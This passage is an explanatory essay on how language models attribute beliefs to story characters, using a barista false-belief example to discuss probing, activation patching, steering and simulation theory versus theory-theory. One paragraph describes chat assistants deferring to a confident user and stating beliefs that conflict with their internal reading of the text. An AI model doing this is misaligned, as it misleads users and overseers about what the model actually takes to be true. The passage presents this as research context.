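# Whether language models attribute beliefs with the machinery they use for their own

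## The question, and what a language model's "own belief" could be

Theory of mind, also called mindreading or folk psychology, is the capacity to represent and reason about what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s, and large language models now pass many of the same tests. Engineers train these models to predict the next word of a text, yet they can answer questions about what a character in a story thinks, even when the character is wrong. How they arrive at these answers is unsettled. A model might apply its ordinary reasoning to the information the character has, or it might track the character's belief by some separate means, such as a learned rule about who knows what.

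An *attributed belief* is what a model takes another agent to believe, and the model's *own belief* is what the model itself treats as true. Experiments that compare the two are easy to misread because "own belief" can mean at least three things.

### Noor and the milk

Noor is a barista. A customer orders a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor does not see the swap. Does she believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?

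Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. To get this answer by following the story, a model has to register that the pitcher held oat milk and now holds almond milk, and connect the swap with the fact that Noor didn't see it. It also has to keep the old contents available and linked to Noor. When asked what she believes, it has to retrieve oat milk, even though almond milk is both the more recent content and the true one.

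It could also skip all of this and name the milk mentioned more often. In the original wording, "oat milk" occurs three times and "almond milk" once, so this answer about Noor would be right only by coincidence.

In a false-belief task, a character in a story misses a change in the world, and the question is what the character now believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave, someone moves the object, and the child then says where the character will look for it. Young children tend to point to where the object really is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in the survey chapter *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that children develop the ability it tests between the ages of four and six. The task has remained in use because the character's belief differs from the child's, so the child cannot pass by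 reporting her own. The *protagonist* is the character whose belief is in question, and the *observer* is the reader, who knows everything in the story (some papers call this perspective the "oracle").

Noor comes from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. To create false-belief stories with proper controls, they started from a causal template, a diagram of what causes what. A character wants something, perceives the state of an object and forms a belief about it. An event then changes the object. The character either perceives the event or misses it, and acts accordingly. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, with characters such as baristas and pearl divers, and the researchers assembled 25 conditions from each version, for a total of 5,000 test items.

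The two most important conditions differ only in the sentence about whether Noor sees her coworker swap the milk. If she sees it (the true-belief version), the right answer is almond, and if she doesn't (the false-belief version), the right answer is oat. The pitcher's history and the number of times each milk is mentioned are the same in both versions, so the system that counts words fails one of them. In another control, the milk isn't swapped, and a musician starts playing while Noor works instead.

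Gandhi and colleagues give credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also passes the true-belief version of the same story. Otherwise a model that missed the swap would get credit for understanding that Noor didn't see it. Scores on the two versions can differ widely. When Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, it answered 95 percent of the true-belief versions correctly and 33 percent of the false-belief ones, roughly as expected of a system that mostly reports what is in the pitcher. GPT-4 had already answered both versions correctly for 97 percent of the stories when the text did not state Noor's initial belief.

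So capable models have been able to do this for years. But passing the pair doesn't show how a model does it. The model could have learned that "sees" goes with the new state of things and "does not see" with the old one, without representing Noor's belief as a belief.

### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Simulation theorists think we work out others' mental states by running our own mental processes on pretend inputs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simulation theory* (2000) describes this as reusing, in imagination, the same mental resources we use for our own thinking. To answer the question about Noor, we set the swap aside, imagine having seen what she saw, and ask ourselves what is in the pitcher.

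Theory-theorists think that we attribute beliefs by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares this knowledge to "naïve physics", the everyday theory people use to predict how objects will behave. Here, we would apply the knowledge that someone who saw the pitcher filled, and missed a later change, goes on believing what she saw.

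Both routes lead to "oat milk", but through different processes. On the simulation view, the process that takes the whole story to "almond" runs a second time on a shorter story and gives "oat". On the theory view, a further process takes what Noor did not see as a premise and draws a conclusion about her belief. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) leave open whether either view helps much with language models, given that psychologists have not settled the matter for people. The distinction does at least give experimenters something to look for inside the model.

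A model could represent Noor's belief that the pitcher holds oat milk in the same format as its own belief that the pitcher holds almond milk, yet compute the two differently. An experiment showing that a model represents two beliefs alike therefore doesn't show that it computes them alike, and simulation theory is a claim about how they are computed.

### How researchers look inside a model

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes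 as it processes a particular text.

The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. No layer replaces it wholesale. Each layer takes the vector as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. A much later layer can therefore still use what an early layer adds, which is why van Duijn and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel.

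Part of each layer works on one position at a time, while *attention heads* move information between positions. A head scores the earlier positions for their relevance to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of their information. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. In Noor's story, the oat milk goes into the pitcher near the beginning and the answer comes at the end. Some head, or more likely a chain of them, has to carry "oat" to the answer, past a more recent "almond".

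To find out whether activations hold a given piece of information, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train to read a property off them. Zhu and colleagues gave a model the Noor story followed by a statement about the pitcher, and recorded the output of every attention head at the final token. For each head they then fitted a set of probe weights $w$ and an offset $b$ in

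$$\hat{y} = \sigma(x \cdot w + b)$$

where $x$ is the head's activation vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $\hat{y}$ estimates how probable it is that the statement is true. For whom it is true depends on the labels used in training, and they used two sets:

| Story | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True for Noor | True for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
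| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

We need both versions of the story to distinguish Noor's belief from the observer's. When she sees the swap, the two beliefs are always the same, so with only those stories nobody could tell which one a probe had found. With only the stories in which she misses it, the beliefs would always be opposites, and a probe for one would be a probe for the other with the sign reversed.

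Using both also makes Noor's column harder to predict than the observer's. The observer's label depends only on whether the statement fits what is now in the pitcher. Noor's also depends on whether she saw the swap, and neither fact helps predict her label without the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these two facts gives the right label in all four rows. So if a probe predicts Noor's column well across many new stories, the model has probably already combined the two facts. Zhu and colleagues report such success for a minority of heads.

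That would show what the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it, a limitation van Duijn and colleagues call the "causal gap" of probing. Networks compute many things on the way to an answer, and some of what a probe picks up may be by-products that play no part in producing that answer. More powerful probes may also learn to solve the task themselves from simpler information in the activations.

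To show that a model uses a piece of information, the experimenter has to change it and watch the output. *Activation patching* does this by transplant. Run the model on the version in which Noor sees the swap and save its activations. Run it on the version in which she does not, but at one chosen place, say a single head at the last token, put in the saved activation. Then see how far the answer moves from "oat" towards "almond". The usual measure is

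$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unseen}}}{P_{\text{seen}} - P_{\text{unseen}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the answer "almond". Suppose it is 0.9 when Noor sees the swap, 0.1 when she does not, and 0.7 in the patched run. The effect is then 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75: the transplant has carried over three quarters of the difference between the stories.

*Steering* does not require a second story. The experimenter picks a direction in the space of activations, often the weights of a probe, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. If adding the direction for "true for Noor" changes the model's answers about Noor, the direction probably matters to those answers. Random directions must be tested too, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb the model. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison and found that random directions hardly changed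 the scores, whereas some of the probe directions did. Strong steering along a direction that worked also produced more answers that their grading could not recognise, so even successful steering had side effects.

Both kinds of intervention keep the input text fixed and alter something inside the model, so any change in the answer must come from that alteration. This is much better evidence than a probe can give that the model uses what was altered, but it does not show how the model formed the belief. Patching an early layer at the words "does not see" may well flip the answer, but only because the patch in effect edits the story. Where in the model a patch works, and at which word, is often more informative than the fact that it works. Such evidence remains scarce. Van Duijn and colleagues, who grade the research on each cognitive ability of language models, rate the work on theory of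 mind as extensive for behaviour and "sparse" for both probing and intervention.

### Three senses of "own belief"

Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's column as the model's own belief, which is a sensible choice for their experiment. But "the model's own belief" has two other natural readings, each with its own body of research.

One thing a model's "own belief" could be is its world knowledge, such as that almonds are nuts (most text says so, though a botanist would object). Training puts this knowledge into the weights, where it persists across conversations until further training changes it. Researchers look for it with *truth probes*, which are linear probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe one by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that sorted unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer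 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

Zhu and colleagues measured the model's reading of the present text, in this case that the pitcher now holds almond milk. The model works this out from the words in its context window, the stretch of text it is processing, so its training data need not have mentioned Noor. The belief disappears when the text does. Knowledge in the weights and knowledge from the context behave differently even when their content is the same. Models that have learned in training that A is B often fail to produce that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models reverse the same facts without difficulty when those facts are in the context window.

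Calling this reading the model's own belief is a little odd, since the pitcher doesn't exist. One could object that the model takes almond milk to be in the pitcher only within the story, so the observer's belief is one more attributed belief, the narrator's. This objection has some force. A defender could reply that the model presumably processes a true report from a real café in the same way. That may be right, but someone would have to test it.

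A model's own belief could also be what the assistant says it believes. Companies train chat models further to answer as an assistant, and this assistant writes sentences that begin "I believe". Training shapes these sentences as it shapes any other output, and they need not match anything inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgments followed its own internal probabilities no more closely than they followed those of other models. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from truth probes that a model can give a wrong answer even when its middle layers separate the true statement from the false one. By the standard for probes, this shows that the truth was available inside the model, but not whether the model used it.

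In a slightly longer version of Noor's story, all three would conflict. The narrator adds that in Noor's town almonds are the eggs of a small bird. The user then insists that the pitcher holds oat milk and asks the assistant what it believes. Chat models often defer to a confident user, so the assistant might well write "I believe it is oat milk". The weights would still encode that almonds are nuts. The model's reading of the text would be that almonds are eggs and that the pitcher holds almond milk, and a probe for the observer's belief might show this even as the assistant writes "oat". Noor, who missed the swap, also believes the pitcher holds oat milk. With the same model and story, an experimenter would therefore find that her belief agrees with the assistant's statement but conflicts with the model's reading of the text.

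Results about one sense of "own belief" therefore cannot be applied to another without further work. A truth probe trained on facts about the world may fail on statements about Noor's pitcher. Fine-tuning that changes what an assistant writes about itself may not change how it reads stories. Evidence that a model uses the same heads for Noor's belief about the pitcher and for the pitcher's real contents would not show where the model gets the other beliefs it attributes to her. Noor presumably believes that almonds are nuts, for example, though nobody in the original story mentions it. If a model attributes that belief to her, it may be drawing on its own world knowledge. Testing this would require changing what the weights encode about almonds and then asking the model about Noor.

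## The simulation view: one's own reasoning run on another's information

Suppose that, after the swap, a guest with a nut allergy asks Noor whether the milk in the pitcher is safe to drink. Noor thinks it is oat milk, so she will think it is safe for the guest. Readers work this out easily, although nobody in the story mentions what oats contain or what Noor knows about them. According to simulation theorists, readers pretend that the pitcher holds oat milk, ask themselves whether it is safe, and take their answer to be Noor's.

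The idea has old roots, including Adam Smith's account of sympathy, but its current form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published separate papers against theory-theory. In *Replication and Functionalism*, Heal contrasted a "replicative" strategy for understanding others with a "functional" one and argued that we use the first. Alvin Goldman took up the view in 1989 and set it out most fully in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006).

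Gordon began with how people predict their own actions. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes his example. Gordon imagines hearing footsteps in his basement, asks himself what to do now, and comes to a pretend decision. The footsteps are imaginary, but he really believes that such a sound would probably mean an intruder and that an intruder would be awful, and these beliefs shape the pretend decision as they would a real one. Gordon thought we predict other people the same way, but adjust for relevant differences between them and ourselves.

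### From pretend input to conclusion

A simulation of Noor starts with a pretend input. The reader could pretend "I believe the pitcher holds oat milk" or simply "the pitcher holds oat milk". Davies recommends the second, which is about the pitcher rather than a belief. A mechanism that takes in claims about beliefs and produces further claims about beliefs might just be applying a theory of psychology, and then simulation theory would collapse into its rival. A mechanism that goes from "this is oat milk" to "this has no nuts in it" contains knowledge about milk instead. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, doubts that this avoids the problem, because the reader still starts from a thought about what Noor believes and ends with another one. But Davies's distinction is useful to experimenters, who can look inside a language model for a state about the milk, somewhere between the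 words about Noor and the answer about her.

The reader then runs their own reasoning on the pretend input. Goldman set two conditions for this to give the right result. The reader must start in a state relevantly like the other person's, and the process that carries the simulation forward must also be relevantly like the other person's. If both conditions hold, the two people will end up in matching states. The reader doesn't need to know how the process works.

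Simulation theorists describe reasoning of this kind as running "off-line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside, so he decides to go in and does. Someone at home who imagines having Frank's belief and desire will reach an imagined decision to go in, but will stay at home. In the same way, a reader can conclude on Noor's behalf that the milk is safe without being willing to serve it to anyone with a nut allergy.

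While simulating Noor, the reader has to keep the two sets of beliefs apart, which is called quarantine. The reader's knowledge of the swap must stay out of the simulation, or the simulated Noor will conclude that the milk is dangerous, and her conclusion that the milk is safe must stay out of the reader's own beliefs. Quarantine cannot be total, because the simulation needs the reader's knowledge that oats are not nuts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, can infer within the imagining that people in Rome speak French.

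So the simulator has to use most of their own knowledge but hold back a few particular facts. Simulation theorists think holding facts back takes effort, and that by default we attribute our own current beliefs to others. They therefore expect people to make egocentric errors, and psychologists do find these. In the "curse of knowledge", for example, people assume that others know what they know.

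### Whether one must recognise one's own state first

The reader now has a pretend conclusion, "the milk is safe", but still has to attribute it to Noor as a belief. Goldman and Gordon disagree about how the reader does this.

In Goldman's account, the reader first simulates, then introspects the resulting state and classifies it as a belief, and finally judges that Noor has a belief of that kind. By introspection he means a process that takes the neural properties of a state as input and gives its type as output. So nobody can attribute beliefs to others this way without first being able to recognise their own beliefs.

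Gordon thought that introspection was unnecessary. He drew on the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation about how we answer questions about our own beliefs. If someone asks me whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I consider the cities rather than my own mind, and if I conclude that Manchester is bigger, I say that I believe it. Gordon called this the "ascent routine" and argued that we also use it inside a simulation. The reader, pretending to be Noor, asks whether the milk is safe, and the answer "yes" already reports what Noor believes.

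If Goldman is right and his account carries over to language models, a model that attributes beliefs by simulation needs some way to register what kind of state it is in. If Gordon is right, the model only has to answer a question about the world from restricted information. Gordon's account requires less of the model, and in that respect is easier to imagine in a system trained to predict text. Critics object that the ascent routine is hard to extend to hopes, fears and intentions, but Evans devised it for belief.

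### The argument from economy

Simulation theorists often appeal to economy. Why store laws about how people decide, when one has a decision-making mechanism anyway and could use that? Put so briefly, this is not very persuasive, since a few laws might be cheap to store. Heal's 1994 paper contains the makings of a stronger argument, which concerns inference:

1. What someone infers from a belief depends on what the belief is about.
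2. To predict the inference, one therefore needs about as much knowledge of the subject as to make it.
3. Anyone who can make the inference already has this knowledge and a way of reasoning with it.
4. A second store of the same knowledge, kept for predicting other people, would be costly and would add little, provided that those people reason much as the predictor does.
5. So people probably predict others' inferences by making the inferences themselves.

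For the first premise, a general rule about minds might tell the reader that people who believe a drink contains no nuts will believe it safe for someone with a nut allergy. That is true and useful, but it doesn't settle whether Noor believes that *this* drink contains no nuts. She infers that from the fact that oats are a cereal, which is a fact about oats rather than about minds. Heal accepts that people know general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she denies that they have a theory from which they could derive what a person with a particular set of beliefs will conclude.

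The second premise is easy to underestimate because Noor's inference looks so short. Noor would conclude something different if the oat milk carton had a warning about traces of nuts, if Noor remembered steaming almond milk in the same pitcher a minute ago, or if the guest mentioned that she also reacts to oats. Nobody could list all such complications in advance. AI researchers have long struggled with a version of this difficulty called the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of specifying which facts bear on a conclusion and which a reasoner can ignore. Heal points out that theory-theorists must credit us with a tacit solution to it that we acquired as small children. The reader of Noor's story only needs to be able to think sensibly about milk, which doesn't require a solution in the form of a theory.

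The third premise is hard to dispute for adults predicting each other's everyday inferences. The fourth depends on how similar the two people are. In a later paper, discussed in Nichols and Stich's *Rethinking Co-cognition* (1998), Heal coined the word "co-cognition" for thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. She said it works because people's thoughts tend to follow the connections between things. If oats really contain no nuts, both Noor and the reader will tend to think so. Nichols and Stich reply that truth is irrelevant, because two people who share a false theory can predict each other perfectly well. If Noor and the reader both thought that oats were nuts, the reader would correctly predict that she would turn the guest away.

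Their amendment seems right, and it clarifies the argument's scope. Simulation is more economical when the two people share background knowledge. If Noor alone thinks that oats are nuts, the reader has to know this and add it to the pretend inputs, and for someone with enough strange beliefs, simulation would no longer be more economical. The argument also doesn't fully establish its conclusion, since people might consult a single store of knowledge without pretending anything. It makes a second store of knowledge unlikely, but it makes it only somewhat more likely that people re-run their own reasoning.

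Heal thought that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. She saw this as a claim about how a person's abilities fit together, to be defended largely by philosophical argument, and didn't think brain research could simply settle it. Goldman treated simulation theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, and anyone who tests it by looking inside a language model is following his approach.

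### Why predicting text might favour simulation

Language models learn from text by many people, who disagree with each other and are often wrong. For example, a man might write a letter without having heard that the bridge into town has closed. To predict how the letter continues, a model has to work out that he will expect to drive across, and perhaps that he will promise to arrive by noon. Most of this follows from facts about bridges, cars and distances, and very little from facts about him. The model needs those general facts for many other texts too.

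A shared store of knowledge is economical because a model has a fixed number of weights, and those that hold a second copy of what it knows about bridges are not available for anything else. Sharing also makes better use of the training data, because a fact learned from one author immediately improves predictions about every other author who knows it.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes a similar argument against theory-theory. He thinks it would be "cognitively wasteful" to store a very large number of theories about other people, and he proposes as a design principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should simulate it with its own thinking process. He bases this advice to engineers mainly on the psychology of children, and it does not establish what existing models do.

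Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried building the idea into a system on a very small scale, inspired by Gordon's 1986 paper. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and used its network as the starting point for a second system. The second system then watched a different agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random, and it learned to imitate the purposeful agent despite the decoy. It did far better than random movement, but they report no comparison with a system that started from scratch, so it is hard to say how much the first agent's network helped.

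Economy may not have the same effect in a language model as Heal's argument suggests it has in us. Large models have room for some duplication, and training isn't guaranteed to find the most economical arrangement. Models' failure to reverse facts they learned in training is a reason for caution, because a single well-organised store would presumably allow retrieval in both directions.

A second difficulty is deciding which reasoning counts as the model's "own". A person's belief-forming mechanism mainly forms the beliefs the person acts on, and simulation reuses it to work out what someone else believes. A model trained only to predict text has no such division. Working out what is in the pitcher and working out what Noor thinks is in it both help the model predict the next word, so it isn't obvious which would be the secondary use. The simulation view is still testable, because one can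 check whether the same components do both.

### Four predictions

Philosophers disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Goldman's original answer was resemblance. Susan Hurley argued for reuse, meaning that the same mechanism has to produce both states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a fictional "super-reasoner" called Rosanna, who forms a mental image of a banana by applying her detailed knowledge of vision. Her image resembles what someone looking at a banana sees, but she hasn't used her visual system to make it, so Hurley would not count it as simulation. Goldman pointed out that reuse alone isn't enough either. If I visualise the Golden Gate Bridge, I reuse my visual system, but I am not simulating a person who is looking at a banana. The encyclopedia's definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

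This suggests a compact way to state the view for a language model. Let $s$ be the full story and $s_N$ the story as Noor has it, without the swap. Let $K$ be the model's world knowledge and $f$ the process by which it draws conclusions from a text. Then, for the question whether the milk is safe,

$$\text{own belief} = f(s, K) = \text{unsafe}, \qquad \text{attributed belief} = f(s_N, K) = \text{safe}.$$

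Each of the four predictions covers a different part of the simulation view. The model represents its own belief and the belief it attributes in the same format (shared representation), gets the attributed belief by running $f$ on $s_N$ (re-run), uses the same $K$ for both (joint change), and can compute the attributed belief without disturbing its own (quarantine).

If a model reuses its own reasoning machinery for other people's beliefs, it should represent a given content the same way whoever holds the belief. An attention head applies the same weights to every vector it receives. Suppose one direction in the residual stream represented "oat milk" when the pitcher really held oat milk, and an unrelated direction represented it when only Noor thought so. A head that had learned to respond to the first direction would not respond to the second. The model also needs to mark whose belief it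 is, but the representation of the content should be the same, at least where the shared machinery uses it.

Suppose a linear probe trained to decode what the pitcher actually contains cannot decode what Noor thinks it contains at any layer, but a probe trained directly on Noor's beliefs can. That would count against the simulation view. Without the second probe, the first probe's failure might only mean that the model doesn't represent Noor's belief at all. If the first probe did decode her belief, that would be weak evidence for simulation, because the model could represent both beliefs the same way but compute them differently.

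**Re-run.** Before answering a question about Noor, the model enters a state like the one it would be in if it had only her information and someone asked it about the milk directly. Given only $s_N$ and asked whether the guest can have the milk, it might go from "oat milk" to "no nuts" to "safe". Given the full story and a question about Noor, it should take the same steps, and interfering with them should change the answer.

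The guest is important to this test. In the usual kind of language model, information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the vectors at the words before the swap are the same as if the story had stopped there, and they still hold "oat". If the question is only what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, the model can copy the answer from those positions without re-running anything. The guest arrives only after the swap, so the model can't copy the answer about the guest and has to infer it.

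A transformer can re-run the same weights because it applies the same layers at every position in the text. But each position passes through each layer only once, so the re-run would have to happen at different words from the original run, such as those in the question about Noor. If the model instead used later layers that had learned to do the same work, it would have a second mechanism with the same logic. Heal raised this possibility about people, and simulation theorists disagree about whether it would count as simulation.

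An answer that doesn't depend on the intermediate steps would be evidence against the prediction. The model might never represent "no nuts" on Noor's behalf, or it might represent it but give the same answer when an experimenter removes that representation. Similarity between the two runs would be weak evidence for the prediction because the two texts share most of their words, so the state behind the answer about Noor should also be closer to the state the model reaches from $s_N$ than to the one it reaches from the version in which she sees the swap.

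The simulation view predicts that changing a model's world knowledge will also change what it expects others to infer. Suppose an experimenter edits the weights so that the model treats oats as nuts, thoroughly enough that it advises people with nut allergies against oat milk. If asked about Noor, who still thinks the pitcher holds oat milk, the model should now answer that she will think it unsafe for someone with a nut allergy. Its answers about whether she thinks the milk is cold should not change. The edit has to be in the weights because, if the story stated that oats were nuts, Noor might have heard about it too. The model must also treat the new fact as common knowledge, since a good simulator would not attribute a little-known discovery to Noor.

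If the model's own verdict on oat milk changed but the one it attributed to Noor didn't, with nothing in the story to set her apart, that would suggest a separate store of knowledge about what people infer. If both changed, the result would be harder to interpret, as Heal shows with a thought experiment. She imagines someone predicting how other people's hearts will behave by unhooking their own and experimenting on it. If an illness changed that heart, a whole group of predictions would change together while the rest stayed the same. But the same would happen if the person were using a theory of hearts and someone altered one of its statements. Joint change therefore shows which knowledge an attribution depends on, but not how the model uses it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in a 1992 passage that Davies quotes, were nevertheless prepared to count a shared store in favor of simulation,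 because they took theory-theorists to be committed to a theory kept outside the system we use to make our own decisions.

**Quarantine** means that attributing a belief to someone else leaves the model's own belief intact. After answering that Noor thinks the milk is safe, the model should be as confident as before that it isn't. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.05 when asked about the milk itself, but 0.40 when asked again after a question about Noor. That increase would count against quarantine only if text that mentioned oat milk equally often, without attributing any belief, did not have the same effect. Otherwise the model might just be responding to the repeated word.

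Perfect quarantine would not favour simulation, because a model that kept a separate record of Noor's beliefs would also have no trouble leaving its own alone. A failure would refute the claim that the model simulates *well*, but it might be the best sign that it simulates at all, since beliefs are more likely to leak between two runs of one process than between two separate records. Leaks from the model's own beliefs into Noor's could be evidence of simulation for the same reason. If a model gets Noor wrong mainly by giving her its own belief, and does so more often when the story is long or complicated, it is making the egocentric errors that simulation theorists expect of people. If it were just as likely to name a third kind of milk, its errors would not support simulation theory.

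## Three rival views of where attributed beliefs come from

Egocentric errors fit the simulation view, but people also misjudge each other's beliefs in ways that are hard to explain as attributing their own knowledge to others. In an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow beads. Both watched a bead from the first dish go into an opaque bag, but only the child knew it was green. The experimenter asked the child what colour the adult thought it was. A child who attributed their own knowledge to the adult would have said green, but the great majority of the four-year-olds said red, and none said yellow.

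*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) explains their answer by a rule that children of this age seem to follow: people who don't know something get it wrong. Saxe thinks that adults also attribute beliefs by applying rules about minds, though better ones. This view is the oldest rival to simulation theory. Two more have arisen with language models. A model might just keep track of who did what to which object, using nothing specific to minds. Or it might have no beliefs of its own for a simulation to start from.

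### Separate knowledge about minds

According to theory-theorists, our knowledge of minds is tacit and consists of rules that connect what people perceive, believe, want and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Someone who looks at an object in good conditions, with working eyes, will normally see it. Someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will normally decide to take that action. Robins explains in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* that most theory-theorists compare such rules to those of grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state.

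Researchers who think people attribute beliefs by applying rules disagree about where the rules come from. Some think that children work them out from evidence, much as scientists do. Others think that much of this knowledge is innate and matures in a module, a part of the mind dedicated to mental states. That would explain why theory of mind seems to develop in much the same way across cultures. A language model starts training with random weights, so it has no obvious counterpart to innate knowledge, but training might still produce a specialised module.

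Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols count any internally represented body of information about psychological processes as a theory, so the rules need not look like laws. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, they argue that theory-theory in this broad sense and off-line simulation are the only plausible explanations of how people predict each other's behaviour, and that the two are mutually exclusive. Their broad definition is the right one for language models because nobody expects to find explicitly written psychological laws in the weights.

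Part of the case for such knowledge comes from mental states that nobody can observe. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, borrows an example from Ian Apperly. A man arrives at his gym early on a Monday, finds it closed and remembers that it is a national holiday. Nobody could have seen him forgetting the holiday, and forgetting it didn't feel like anything to him, yet readers understand at once that he forgot. Simulating the man might let them recreate his belief that it was an ordinary Monday, but it wouldn't explain how he came to believe this when he had known about the holiday. To explain that, they need to know something about memory.

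The best-known part of the case is the *argument from error*, which Stich and Nichols first used against simulation theory. Saxe introduces it with an example in which an inner tube comes down a spiral water slide that ends a foot above a pool, and people have to draw the tube's path to the water. Many draw a path that keeps curving the way the slide did, and almost nobody draws one that curves the other way. Someone who tested this with a scale model would also make mistakes, but those mistakes would scatter around the right answer. When people's errors all go in one direction, they are probably applying a mistaken theory.

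Our errors about other people's minds often lean in one direction, whereas they should scatter if we use our own minds as models of other people's. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives, separately, how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected even more bias. If people had predicted their spouse's answers by running their own judgement, they would have expected their spouse to take about equal responsibility for both.

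Simulationists usually reply that a sound process gives wrong results when it starts from wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for the curse of knowledge, where people fail to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation. She denies that it helps with the other errors, because simulationists would still have to explain why people choose wrong inputs in just this pattern. The husbands and wives would have had to add a pretend wish to look good, which would most naturally come from a belief that people are self-serving, and that belief is a piece of theory.

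The bead results are easier for simulationists to explain. Perhaps the children overdo quarantine, so they hold back "green", consider what else could have come out of that dish, and arrive at red. This explains why none of them said yellow, but not why a child who only has to set aside *which* bead it was should treat green as ruled out. The obvious explanation is still that the children assume people who don't know get it wrong. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies to examples of both kinds, from children and from adults, and maintains that simulation theory can account for the systematic pattern too.

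Even so, the marriage study is hard to explain unless people's beliefs about minds at least help choose the inputs to the simulation. Saxe allows for such a hybrid, but points out that it loses much of the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

A theory-theorist should expect a language model to have components that infer what a character believes from what the character saw or heard, whatever the subject. Disabling them should impair the model's answers about what Noor believes and what the man who hasn't heard about the bridge closure believes, but not its answers about milk and bridges themselves. Systematic errors would be weaker evidence in a model than in people. The training text contains many spouses who expect the worst of each other, so a model that makes the same mistake may only be predicting what people write.

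### A mixed account

In their book *Mindreading* (2003), Nichols and Stich partly withdrew the argument from error. Saxe reports that they noticed people often fail to predict others' perceptual illusions and biased decisions, but are better at predicting their inductive inferences. They concluded that we should presume, at least initially, that accurate predictions come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. On their mixed account, we use our own inference to predict what others will infer, but rely largely on information about minds to work out what they see, want and believe in the first place.

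Saxe rejects the presumption because people keep simplified theories that usually give the right answer with little effort, so an accurate prediction can come from a theory too. She is right that accuracy is a poor test for simulation. A better argument for the mixed account is Heal's point that predicting an inference takes about as much knowledge of the subject as making it. Heal ended up with a mixed view that gives simulation the larger part. She thinks we simulate when one thought leads rationally to another, and need a theory for other kinds of cause, such as when we want to predict how a drug will affect someone's state of mind.

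On the mixed account, the model computes $f(s_N, K)$ for Noor in two stages. It first uses information about minds to produce $s_N$, the story as Noor understands it, by removing the swap she did not see. It then applies its own reasoning $f$ to infer that Noor, who believes the milk is oat milk, will conclude that the guest can drink it. If this account is right, an experimenter should find components specific to minds at the first stage and components shared with the model's own reasoning at the second.

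In false-belief tasks, researchers usually ask only questions like what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, which test only the first stage. Even conclusive proof that a model answers this question by applying rules about seeing and believing would not count against the mixed account. To test the second stage, researchers need questions like the guest's.

### Keeping track without a concept of belief

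A language model has to keep track of many things that aren't minds, such as which bowl the flour went into in a recipe or who has the key in a detective story. It might answer questions about Noor with the same general-purpose machinery. When she fills the pitcher, the model links Noor, the pitcher and oat milk. When the coworker makes the swap, it links the coworker, the pitcher and almond milk. When a question mentions Noor and the pitcher, the model looks up the milk it has linked to both. If Noor sees the swap, the model also links her to almond milk, and the newer link replaces the older one. The "lookback" mechanism that researchers have traced in such stories works much like this.

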